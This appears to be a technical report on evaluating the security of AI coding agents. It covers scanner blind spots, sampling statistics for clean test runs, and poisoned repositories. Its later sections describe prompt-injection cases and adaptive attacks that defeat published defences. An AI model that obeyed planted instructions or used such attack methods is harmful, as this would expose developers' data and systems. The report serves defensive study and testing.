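Plugin4Shell, which the company Air Security disclosed in September 2026, is a failure to verify code rather than a prompt injection. Four coding agents requested the reviewed version of a plug-in but never checked that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plug-in's repository could substitute other code without having to manipulate the model with text. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 21 September, Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it was retiring the affected product.

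### Confirmed losses

Confirming a loss would require evidence that an attacker's text reached an agent, that the agent acted on it, and that somebody lost data, money or control of a system as a result. The census shows only that people posted the text. Microsoft's documentation bot case also provides evidence that the agent acted, but no evidence of a loss. In the demonstrations, the researchers were the attackers.

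The coding assistant Cline may have been the target of a more complete attack. On 28 January 2026, an attacker opened an issue on its public repository. The personal blog astral100 lists the case, under the heading "The Bot That Installed Another Bot", as one of three incidents in which coding assistants acted as confused deputies. If an agent did install software for an outsider, the injection had a real effect, though that alone doesn't establish what anyone lost. The census's list of 43 attacks doesn't include Cline's repository, although the archive part of the study covered January 2026.

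The shortage of documented losses is weak evidence that losses are rare. A stolen token works for anyone who has it, and a company that finds an intruder using one may never learn that an agent leaked it. The agent's log could show this, but many workflows run on temporary machines that disappear when the job ends.

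## What static analysis misses in generated code

When an agent's log is lost, the code it wrote may be all that is left to examine. Static analysis is the easiest way to examine it, but a scanner can pass code that an attacker could exploit immediately.

### Matching rules and tracking data

The simplest scanners look for constructions that somebody has already listed as risky. Bandit parses a Python file into a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts, and runs its checks on the tree. One check in an old version, documented in OpenStack's *bandit.blacklists package*, simply looks for calls to any of 14 listed functions that open a web address. Each call produces a warning of medium severity, because such functions may also open local files. If a program opens addresses through a library that isn't on the list, the check finds nothing.

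Semgrep's rules resemble the code they match. For the shop, a rule could match any database call whose query joins strings. It would flag the unsafe handler, but also a query made of two fixed strings, which no visitor can influence.

Taint tracking reduces such false alarms by following the data. The analyser has a list of sources, where outside data enters the program, and a list of sinks, where that data can do harm. In the shop's handler, it marks the order number as tainted because a visitor supplies it. The mark passes to every variable that receives the number and to the query text that includes it. When the marked text reaches the function that runs queries, the analyser reports the path. Operations on a third list, such as converting the data to a whole number, make it safe and remove the mark. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire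 and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL stores the program in a relational database and can follow data from one function to another.

The result is only as accurate as the lists. If the order number passes through a package whose code the analyser doesn't have, the analyser's designers must decide in advance whether the number keeps its mark. Keeping the mark will cause false alarms, and removing it will cause the analyser to miss real weaknesses.

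### Why scanners miss weaknesses

A scanner misses a weakness if nobody has written a rule for it, or if the code takes a form the rule's author did not foresee.

Other weaknesses depend on conditions that exist only while the program runs. If the shop has a page that loads all of a customer's orders into memory, it works for a customer with ten orders but may crash the server for one with ten million. The apparently clean repository that 0DIN's researchers built also relied on run-time conditions, since its harmful command was on an external server.

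A missing authorisation check is harder to find because there is no faulty line to flag. Suppose the model ignores the injected comment and writes the handler with a safe database query. If the handler never checks who placed an order, a customer can still read someone else's order by changing the number in the web address. The code contains no risky call and handles the customer's input safely. To detect the fault, an analyser would need a rule that customers may see only their own orders, because the same code would be correct in a public product catalogue.

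Some operations, such as fixing a random seed, are harmful only in certain programs. A random number generator computes its numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Scientists fix the seed to make a simulation repeatable. In a function that creates password-reset codes, the same line lets anybody who knows the seed work out the codes. Heibel and Lowd used this ambiguity when they had models add a fixed seed to ordinary functions.

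A scanner that flagged every fixed seed would flag many simulations and tests, but one without such a rule would miss the fixed seed used to generate the reset codes. Bandit has a more general rule, which warns that Python's standard random number generators are unsuitable for security purposes. That warning is useful in a login system but irrelevant in a dice game, so the developer has to judge whether it applies. A taint tracker could follow the random numbers to the function that sends reset codes, but only if that function is on its list of sinks. Heibel and Lowd expected a human reviewer to spot the flaws they studied easily.

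### What no analyser can decide

Better rules would prevent many of these misses, but no set of rules could prevent them all. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

No analyser can always tell whether a program will ever run an unsafe query. Suppose one could, and suppose we added an unsafe query to the very end of any program that contains none. The new program would run the query only if the original program finished, so the analyser's answer would reveal whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

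Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analyser, but an imperfect one can still be useful. It can give no answer for some programs, or flag every program it cannot prove safe, which produces false alarms. A team can also choose a property that is easier to check, such as whether every query in the project uses the safe method. A scanner can enforce this rule because it concerns how the code is written rather than what it does. The unsafe handler would fail this check whether or not anyone could exploit it. In practice, most misses probably have more ordinary causes than Rice's theorem, such as a missing rule.

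### Exploits in code that two scanners passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran the scanners Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets to find out what the tools miss. The scanners flagged 701 samples and found nothing in the other 654.

A language model, GPT-5.4-nano, then read each of the 654 files five times and proposed weaknesses. The researchers kept any weakness proposed at least three times, which left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. The same model, with different instructions and tools, then attacked each weakness in five rounds, writing attacks and running them in an isolated container. The researchers counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three rounds ended in a confirmed exploit. They confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.69% of the 654 files.

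Code that passes two scanners can therefore still be exploitable, but the study does not show how often this happens. The model flagged nothing in 419 of the files, so they were not attacked, and the count leaves out any weaknesses they contain. The count may also include false confirmations, because no person checked them. The same model flagged the weaknesses and judged the attacks, so one error could affect both steps, and repeating the process five times would not correct it.

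Pourleyli and colleagues see signs of this in the two classes for weak random numbers, where the model confirmed all 29 cases it had flagged. Confirming a case often required showing only that the generator was not a cryptographic one, which was probably why the model had flagged the case. Whether an attacker could gain anything depends on what the program does with the numbers, as with the fixed seed.

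The samples are also unlike the ordinary output of a coding assistant. Of the 120 confirmations, 106 (88%) came from RedCode, a dataset of risky scenarios for testing coding agents. Another 12 came from CyberNative, a collection of vulnerable code written by language models. The other two came from SecurityEval, which had 37 suspected weaknesses and whose programming tasks are closest to what a developer might ask for. Pourleyli and colleagues say the overall rate should not be used to predict how much clean-looking code from realistic tasks is exploitable.

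The confirmed weaknesses also vary in importance. In the largest group, with 27 cases, an attacker could cause the program to use too much memory or computing time. The model also flagged possible cases of code injection, which is usually much more serious, but confirmed none of them.

Neither scanner reported missing authorisation anywhere in the 1,355 samples, although there were six confirmed cases. Neither reported the class for cryptographically weak generators (CWE-338) either, but this may be partly because of how the scanners' rules are classified. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists Bandit's rule on random numbers under the broader class CWE-330. The scanners did miss the weaknesses in these files, but that doesn't show that they never check for weak random numbers.

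### Similar totals, different programs

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared scanners with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written and then revised after criticising its own work. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, and each task was designed to test for one CWE class. One reviewer checked every program for that class, and a second checked one program per task and agreed very closely with the first. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%.

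Semgrep and the reviewers often disagreed about which programs were secure, even though Semgrep's total looks almost perfect. A made-up example with 100 programs shows how this can happen.

| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Secure | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The scanner passes 60 of the 100 programs, the same number as are secure, but it classifies only 64 correctly (22 vulnerable programs flagged and 42 secure ones passed). The totals match because it misses 18 vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 18 secure ones. A scanner that flagged 40 programs at random would classify about 52 correctly on average. One that flagged 40 secure programs and no vulnerable ones would also pass 60, but it would classify only 20 correctly.

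Semgrep's real results were close to those in the table. It flagged 54% of the vulnerable programs, and 52% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. For CodeQL, the figures were 34% and 67%. Firouzi and Ghafari report that Semgrep matched the reviewers on 65% of programs and CodeQL on 61%. But their other figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL, which would put CodeQL ahead.

These figures also show that a developer learned little from a clean scan. Of all the programs, 39% were vulnerable, compared with about 30% of those that Semgrep passed and about 32% of those that CodeQL passed. The scanners may have done somewhat better than these percentages suggest, because the reviewers looked for only one class of weakness per program, so some apparent false alarms may have been real weaknesses of another class.

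Such errors matter for research too, since researchers often use scanners to grade models. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of code generation published in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight relied on static analysis tools, four of them without any manual inspection.

### Screening code written under attack

Munir and colleagues measured how well scanners catch vulnerable code that models generated with planted comments in their input. Bandit flagged 21.4% of the vulnerable completions, a taint tracker 32.1%, and the language model Phi-3 71.0%. At least one of the three flagged 78.4%, so all three missed more than a fifth of the vulnerable completions.

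Five automated detectors, with no human review, decided which completions counted as vulnerable for these rates, and three of the five were the screens being tested. The 21.6% that passed all three screens must therefore have been flagged only by the other two detectors, which used hand-written patterns and a search for exposed secrets. The screens did better than the rates suggest if some of those flags were false alarms, and worse if all five detectors missed other weaknesses. Munir and colleagues also scored each screen against only the remaining detectors, which lowered Bandit's rate to 20.7% and the combined rate to 74.5%.

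Lunghi and colleagues avoided this circularity on two benchmarks by testing or attacking the finished programs. On a third, RiskyPy, a language model judged the code. Their rows in the table cover only programs that worked.

| Study | Code | Scanner | Share of insecure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunghi and colleagues | SecEvalPlus, tasks based on common weaknesses | Semgrep and Bandit | 4–6% |
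| Munir and colleagues | Web handlers with planted comments | Bandit | 21% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | BaxBench, web applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Semgrep and Bandit | 32% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o's programs | CodeQL | 34% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | GPT-4o's programs | Semgrep | 54% |
| Lunghi and colleagues | RiskyPy, tasks selected because scanners flag the solutions | Semgrep and Bandit | 80–94% |

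A vendor could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 90% or 5% for the same pair of scanners, depending largely on the tasks used to test them. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match, while RiskyPy contains only tasks on which a scanner had already raised a warning.

Scanners can also flag code that is no more likely to be exploitable than the rest. On BaxBench, 41% of DeepSeek's working applications were exploitable, compared with 39% of the ones the scanners flagged.

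### Secure code that does not work

If the shop's handler did nothing, it would pass every scanner, so any method that relies on the absence of warnings would wrongly count the handler as successful.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for making models write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, SafeCoder trains it further on security examples, and PromSec rewrites the prompt repeatedly until a scanner reports no problems. The table gives results as shares of all the programs each method should have produced.

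| Method | CodeQL finds no weakness | Program does not function | Passes functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60% did not function, so at least 58.5% were broken and still passed. When the researchers reversed the security advice in the comments, for example by changing advice to check input into advice not to, CodeQL's pass rate for PromSec rose to 99.4% and the share of broken programs rose to 70.8%. Someone who looked only at CodeQL's results would have concluded that the hostile comments had no effect.

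The last column is less reliable. Tessa and colleagues also report the share of programs that passed both the same tests and every scanner, and for all three methods it is higher than the share that passed the tests, which is impossible. The three methods also use old models, and current ones produce far less broken code. But scanners can pass broken code from any model, because they do not check whether a program does its job.

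### What scanning does well

Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds to check all 1,355 of Pourleyli and colleagues' samples. The two stages that used a language model took almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens, although they covered fewer than half as many files. A team can therefore scan every change to a project, but this kind of attack testing is practical only for selected code.

Scanning is also repeatable. The same version of a scanner with the same rules gives the same result for the same file, and each warning points to a line and a rule that a developer can look up. Human judgement varies more. In a study by Lunghi and colleagues, two experienced engineers labelled 50 programs as secure or not and agreed on only 33.

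Scanners also check code that tests never run. Suppose the shop's handler contained an unsafe query that it used for only one order number in a million. A thousand tests with random order numbers would have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. A scanner would check the rare branch like any other, and the same rule would flag the query there. This is particularly useful against an attacker who hides a weakness behind an unusual condition.

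#### Warnings as feedback

A scanner can also help while a model is writing code. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep each time the model finished a line. When Semgrep raised a warning, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt and let the model continue.

On RiskyPy, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, with 1.7 times as many output tokens. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner did almost as well (63.5%) but needed 18 times as many. The scanner's main advantage here was saving tokens.

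The benefit depended on the model and the task. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly, often because they removed the risky construction and then failed to build a working program without it. All three models also tended to follow incorrect warnings. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep flags the setting that allows this. Despite an instruction to put the task first, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

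A scanner is also a poor measure of the security of code revised using its own feedback. Lunghi and colleagues tested four scanner-guided methods on RiskyPy with three models. The share of working programs without scanner warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge's ratings showed a significant rise in working and secure programs in only two. Part of the apparent improvement came from code that no longer triggered the scanner's rules but was still insecure.

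### What running the code adds

Dynamic testing can show that a warning points to a real weakness, for example by sending a hostile input that makes the handler return every order in the shop.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that uses this kind of evidence. A model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs, without stating the correct result. The system runs the scripts in a sandbox and records what the code does. Fixed rules then check the record for signs of a security violation, and a language model decides the unclear cases. If there was a violation, the coding model receives the script and the record, known as a counterexample, and tries again.

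The researchers compared four kinds of feedback over five rounds with GPT-5.4-mini. They judged the final programs with separate tests that none of the feedback drew on.

| Feedback | Rise in programs it rated secure | Rise in programs that were secure and working |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
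| Tests with expected results, written by a language model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL helped less than FALCON, but its modest rating was more accurate than those of the two methods that relied entirely on a language model's judgement. The last row shows that running the code isn't enough if the tests expect the wrong result. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 judged security correctly in 88% of cases when it saw a record of a single run of the code. It was correct in 61% when it saw only the source code and had to consider many possible runs.

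FALCON helped less in large projects. On 186 tasks in full repositories, it raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed the security tests from 20.3% to 25.3%.

An attack may fail only because the tester chose the wrong input. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, every attack failed on 208 of the 394 suspected weaknesses, and the results for another 46 were unclear. Their containers had no network connection or outside services, so an attack that needed either would have failed even if the weakness was real. Le and colleagues treat a program as untested, not as secure, if none of their scripts produced usable evidence.

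The tester must also know what to look for. To find the missing authorisation check, the tester has to log in as one customer and request another's order, knowing that the shop should refuse. To find that the program restores the same random seed each time it creates a reset code, the tester has to request two codes and compare them, since each looks random by itself. Neither scanning nor testing can be done in advance if an agent writes its code only when it is about to run it.

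## Why one clean test says little about a system that samples its output

A developer who tests the shop's order handler and keeps that exact file learns something about the code customers will use. The developer learns less from testing an agent that will write new code tomorrow, because the model samples each token and may never write the tested program again. If the model picked the most likely token 99% of the time at each of 400 steps, it would write the most likely version of the handler only about 2% of the time. Many of the other versions would differ only in a variable name, but some might build the database query differently.

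Agents vary more, because a small early difference can change which files they read next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software issues. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

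A test of a system that samples its output estimates the probability, p, that a run does something harmful under the test conditions. If p is 10%, a single run will still be clean nine times out of ten.

### What clean runs can rule out

If a run is harmful with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p. For n independent runs with the same p, the chance that all are clean is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one harmful run is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

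Suppose a hundred developers' agents read the stranger's comment, and each independently has a 1% chance of writing the unsafe query. The chance that none of them writes it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

| Chance of harm per exposure | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures | 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
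| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The same formula limits what a tester can conclude from clean results. If all n runs were clean, the tester can find the value of p that would give this result only 5% of the time by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the next hundred exposures would have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful run. After a single clean run, the exact bound is 95%, so the test rules out only rates above that. The 3/n shortcut is rough for small samples. For ten clean runs it gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%. The "about one in four" for Xie and colleagues' ten failed attacks is this exact bound.

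The bound is the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible after the clean runs. It is not an estimate of p, which may be zero. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

### Harm that appears only in large samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a single output can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling finds. The study tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Each model gave one greedy response and 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.0 to each request, and a language model judged whether each response was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy response to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful sampled response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

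The same arithmetic applies to planted instructions, although these were chat requests. The large-sample figures may be somewhat too high, because the judge had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

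Few teams could run 10,000 agent sessions for every test case. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations so that harmful responses become common. They sample from the altered model, then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

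In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the highest probabilities of harmful behaviour among the tested requests. They could predict when such behaviour would emerge across up to a thousand times as many requests. These forecasts are less useful if later inputs differ in kind from the tested ones, as an attacker's text probably would.

### When attempts are not independent

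The formula assumes that every run has the same p and that runs are independent. Three sets of results show how wrong these assumptions can be.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an attack tool optimised on earlier models made 200 attacks in each of 40 coding scenarios. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) involved no attacker. Nine models wrote browser extensions from 140 ordinary descriptions, twelve times each.

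| Test | Harmful share of single attempts | Attempts per case | Cases with any harm, if the formula held | Cases with any harm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Coding scenarios, Claude Opus 5 with thinking | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Browser extensions, GPT-4o | 6.8% | 12 | 80 of 140 | 41 of 140 |

In each test, the failures clustered in some of the cases, so repeated attempts exposed fewer cases than the formula predicts. The overall average also understates the danger in the cases that failed. All successful attacks on Opus 5 occurred in 13 scenarios, where the average success rate was about 1.7%, three times the overall rate. Even so, by running GPT-4o twelve times per description, Liu and colleagues found that 41 descriptions could lead to a vulnerable extension, whereas one run per description would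 have found about 10 such extensions.

Clustering also makes clean results less informative. Suppose testers plant the comment in 20 repositories, run the agent 15 times in each and see no harm in any of the 300 runs. The 1% upper bound applies to the average across those 20 repositories. If the repository alone determines the outcome, the testers have made only 20 trials, and the upper bound for other repositories like these is 14%.

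A single fault in the test can also produce a clean result on every run. For example, the harness might drop the helper module from the context, so that the comment in it never reaches the model. Fu and colleagues avoided this by making sure their planted text reached the model in every case.

The hundred exposures in the shop example may also be linked, since many of the developers may use the same package with the same assistant and settings. In that case, the chance of at least one unsafe query could be well below 63%, but if one appeared, several others probably would too.

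### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

At temperature zero, the same input should always give the same output, but this does not make the output safe for other inputs. Renaming a variable in the handler changes all the token scores slightly, and the token that begins the unsafe query may then score highest. An unsafe output would also be repeatable, so every developer with the same input would get the same weakness.

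The output of a hosted model is often not repeatable, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the model outputs.

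tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) relays the company's experiment on the model Qwen3-235B. At temperature zero, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different responses, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Test results at temperature zero may also misrepresent a product that runs at another temperature. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' comparisons, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at zero. A security test run at the wrong temperature could be off by a similar amount, in either direction.

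### The same attack with different requests

*Beyond the Payload*, the August 2026 study of poisoned repositories, kept the attack fixed and varied what the user did. The attack was a command planted in a project's build or test files that sent a file to an outside server. The command ran whenever the agent ran the poisoned file, so the attack was closer to malicious code than to prompt injection. The study's figures imply that when the task was to run the tests, the agent had not read the poisoned file in about one in six of the successful attacks.

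The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. It combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of added skills and rules, for 48 combinations. The researchers ran each combination in 20 repositories with two placements of the command, for 1,920 runs. They then tested three other pairings of agent and model, without added skills or rules, in about 640 runs each.

| What changed | Runs per condition | Attack success rate | Larger than noise? |
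|---|---|---|---|
| Task: running the tests or fixing a bug | About 480 | 45.5% or 8.6% | Yes |
| Agent, both with GPT-5.4: Codex or OpenCode | About 640 | 22.6% or 7.7% | Yes |
| Wording: four styles | About 480 | 20.5–26.5% | Borderline |
| Added skills and rules: three sets | About 640 | 22.3–25.5% | No |
| Model in Codex: GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 | About 640 | 22.6% or 23.0% | No |

The task had the clearest effect on the attack's success rate. The attack succeeded about five times as often when the task was to run the tests (95% interval 41% to 50%) as when it was to fix a bug (6% to 12%). The tenfold difference for ordinary requests without added skills is less certain, because the lower rate comes from two successes in 40 runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

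The gap between Codex and OpenCode is 15 points, with a margin of error of about four points. Some of it may exist because OpenCode completed fewer of its tasks, 21% compared with 37% for Codex, according to the study's records. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 6.6%, but the same records show that it completed none of its 610 tasks. That suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring, so its low rate is weak evidence of better security.

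The effect of wording is much less certain. If wording made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5% of the time (p = 0.048). The researchers had also picked the three unusual styles from a list of 15 because those three stood out in a preliminary experiment on part of the same benchmark. Selecting styles this way makes a chance difference more likely to look real. When each style was compared separately with the ordinary wording, only the terse style differed significantly, and that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

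Terse requests might lower the rate because they lead the agent to do less work. In one matched pair of runs, the agent made 37 tool calls after a terse request and 52 after an ordinary one. It was no more suspicious in the terse run, but it stopped before it reached the poisoned tests.

Explicit security rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8% but barely changed the attack success rate. The researchers explain that the warning often came after the command had run.

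The study ran each case only once, so it can't separate variation between repositories from variation between repeated runs. This was reasonable for estimating averages, because 40 different cases are more informative than 40 repeats of one. But the published intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about other projects, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent, when all the runs share the same 20 repositories. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual rates, because every condition used the same repositories.

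### Code that exists only when it runs

Once the handler passes its tests, the shop can serve that exact file until somebody changes it. But a script that an agent writes to reset the test database, or a program that an analytics website generates to answer one visitor's question, may exist for only a few seconds. Nobody can review these programs before deployment, because the model has not written them yet.

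In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) describe systems that must run generated code as soon as the model writes it. These systems have no person at an editor to accept or reject suggestions, and human review would be too slow. Conventional security testing is also unsuitable because it normally happens between writing a program and releasing it. Shinde and colleagues propose checking each program just before it runs and restricting what it can do while it runs.

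Testing such a system in advance can only estimate how often it writes something harmful. Suppose the analytics website answers 10,000 questions a day, each with a new program. After 300 clean tests, the rate of harmful programs could still plausibly be 1%, or about 100 a day. To show that the average is below one a day, the operator would need about 30,000 clean, independent tests, using questions typical of its visitors. Even those tests would not cover an attacker, whose questions would not be typical.

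When the same question comes up often, the operator could save a program that has passed its tests and reuse it. For those questions, the operator would again be testing a finished program, but this would not help with new questions.

### Why old results expire

An upper bound on p applies only to the system that produced the clean runs. If the developer changes the model, its settings, its tools or the text it receives, p may change, and the old runs no longer count towards the bound.

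Updating a model can raise or lower the rate at which attacks succeed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 118 vulnerable extensions in 1,680 attempts and Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote 251. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, 7.03% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 but only 0.56% against Opus 5. Part of that improvement may be due to the attack tool, which had been optimised on earlier models. Changing a setting can matter as much as updating the model. When Anthropic turned off extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, the rate for Opus 4.8 rose to 17.44%.

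A developer may not know when a hosted model has changed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) held the agent's version and the model's name constant in their experiments, but they warn that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can still change at any time.

New tools can expose an agent to new hostile text as well as allow new actions. For example, tests run before the shop's developer connected the agent to Sentry would have included no false error reports. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 show that a result in one setting may be a poor guide to another. Without additional safeguards, 0.45% of attacks succeeded in the coding scenarios and 29.7% in a web browser. The attacks and scenarios were different, so the browser may not explain the whole gap.

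Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without intending to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

Repeating the tests after each change will catch large increases in the failure rate but may miss small ones. If an update raised the rate from zero to 1%, 300 new runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If it raised the rate to 0.1%, the chance would be only 26%.

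### What a test report should state

The table shows the main contents of a sound report, using an invented test of the shop's agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trials | 300 runs, 15 in each of 20 repositories |
| Definition of failure | The finished handler lets a visitor alter the database query |
| Result | No failures; 95% upper bound of 1% on average in these repositories, and up to 14% for similar ones |
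| Versions | Exact model and agent versions, and the dates of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature, thinking mode, permissions and approval rules |
| Exposure | The planted comment reached the model in all 300 runs |
| Useful work | The agent produced a working handler in 270 runs |
| Scope | One comment in a Python module; no web pages, outside tools or other wordings |

If there are failures, the test report should give an interval as well as a rate. Three failures in 300 runs is a rate of 1%, but the 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.9%. It also helps to report both the share of attempts that failed and the share of cases with at least one failure, as Anthropic does. The share of failed attempts alone would not have shown that Opus 5 was vulnerable in 13 coding scenarios.

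The settings should include those of the test software. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retries, timeouts and delays in outside services among the reasons trials differ. An agent that times out before it reaches the planted text will look safe.

Reports that compare products need many more trials. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number in advance from the smallest difference that matters. Several studies of agents' task performance, rather than their security, show that comparisons based on too few trials can mislead. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, but the lead later shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. *EvoWeb* (2026) found that the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025 between runs, far more than the 0.001 gap between the two models.

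Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single programming task. When they compared pairings using three runs, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They calculate that a reliable comparison would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

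## Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt

The shop's developer learns a good deal about one planted comment from 300 clean runs, but very little about the next comment, which an attacker may write after seeing the first one fail. Many defences against prompt injection scored almost perfectly on fixed sets of attacks but did worse once attackers adapted to them.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

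Xie and colleagues adapted their unsuccessful attack text from AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with tools for workplace chat, banking, office work and travel. Testers combine its 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 cases. In each case, a tool output contains the planted text, and software checks whether the agent called the tool the attacker wanted. None of the four settings centres on programming, so the scores are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

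*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines three scores for a defence: the attack success rate; utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack; and benign utility, the share of tasks it completes when there is no attack. All three are necessary because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 0%.

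In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of 949 cases to test a model they had trained to resist injection. The model never carried out the attacker's task. If the cases were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.3%, but they used only one of the benchmark's styles of planted text, so they are not 949 different attacks. When an adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases, the same model failed in seven of them, or 8.8%.

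The 0.3% bound applies only to attacks like those tested, and an attacker has good reason to use different ones. People who design defences also know the public benchmarks and may end up fitting a filter or training set to the benchmarks' wording. An attacker can reword an injection without changing its goal. He et al. argue that many defences check whether a text resembles a known injection, when they should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task.

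### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table gives their results for eight of the defences.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
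|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text for attacks | 71% |
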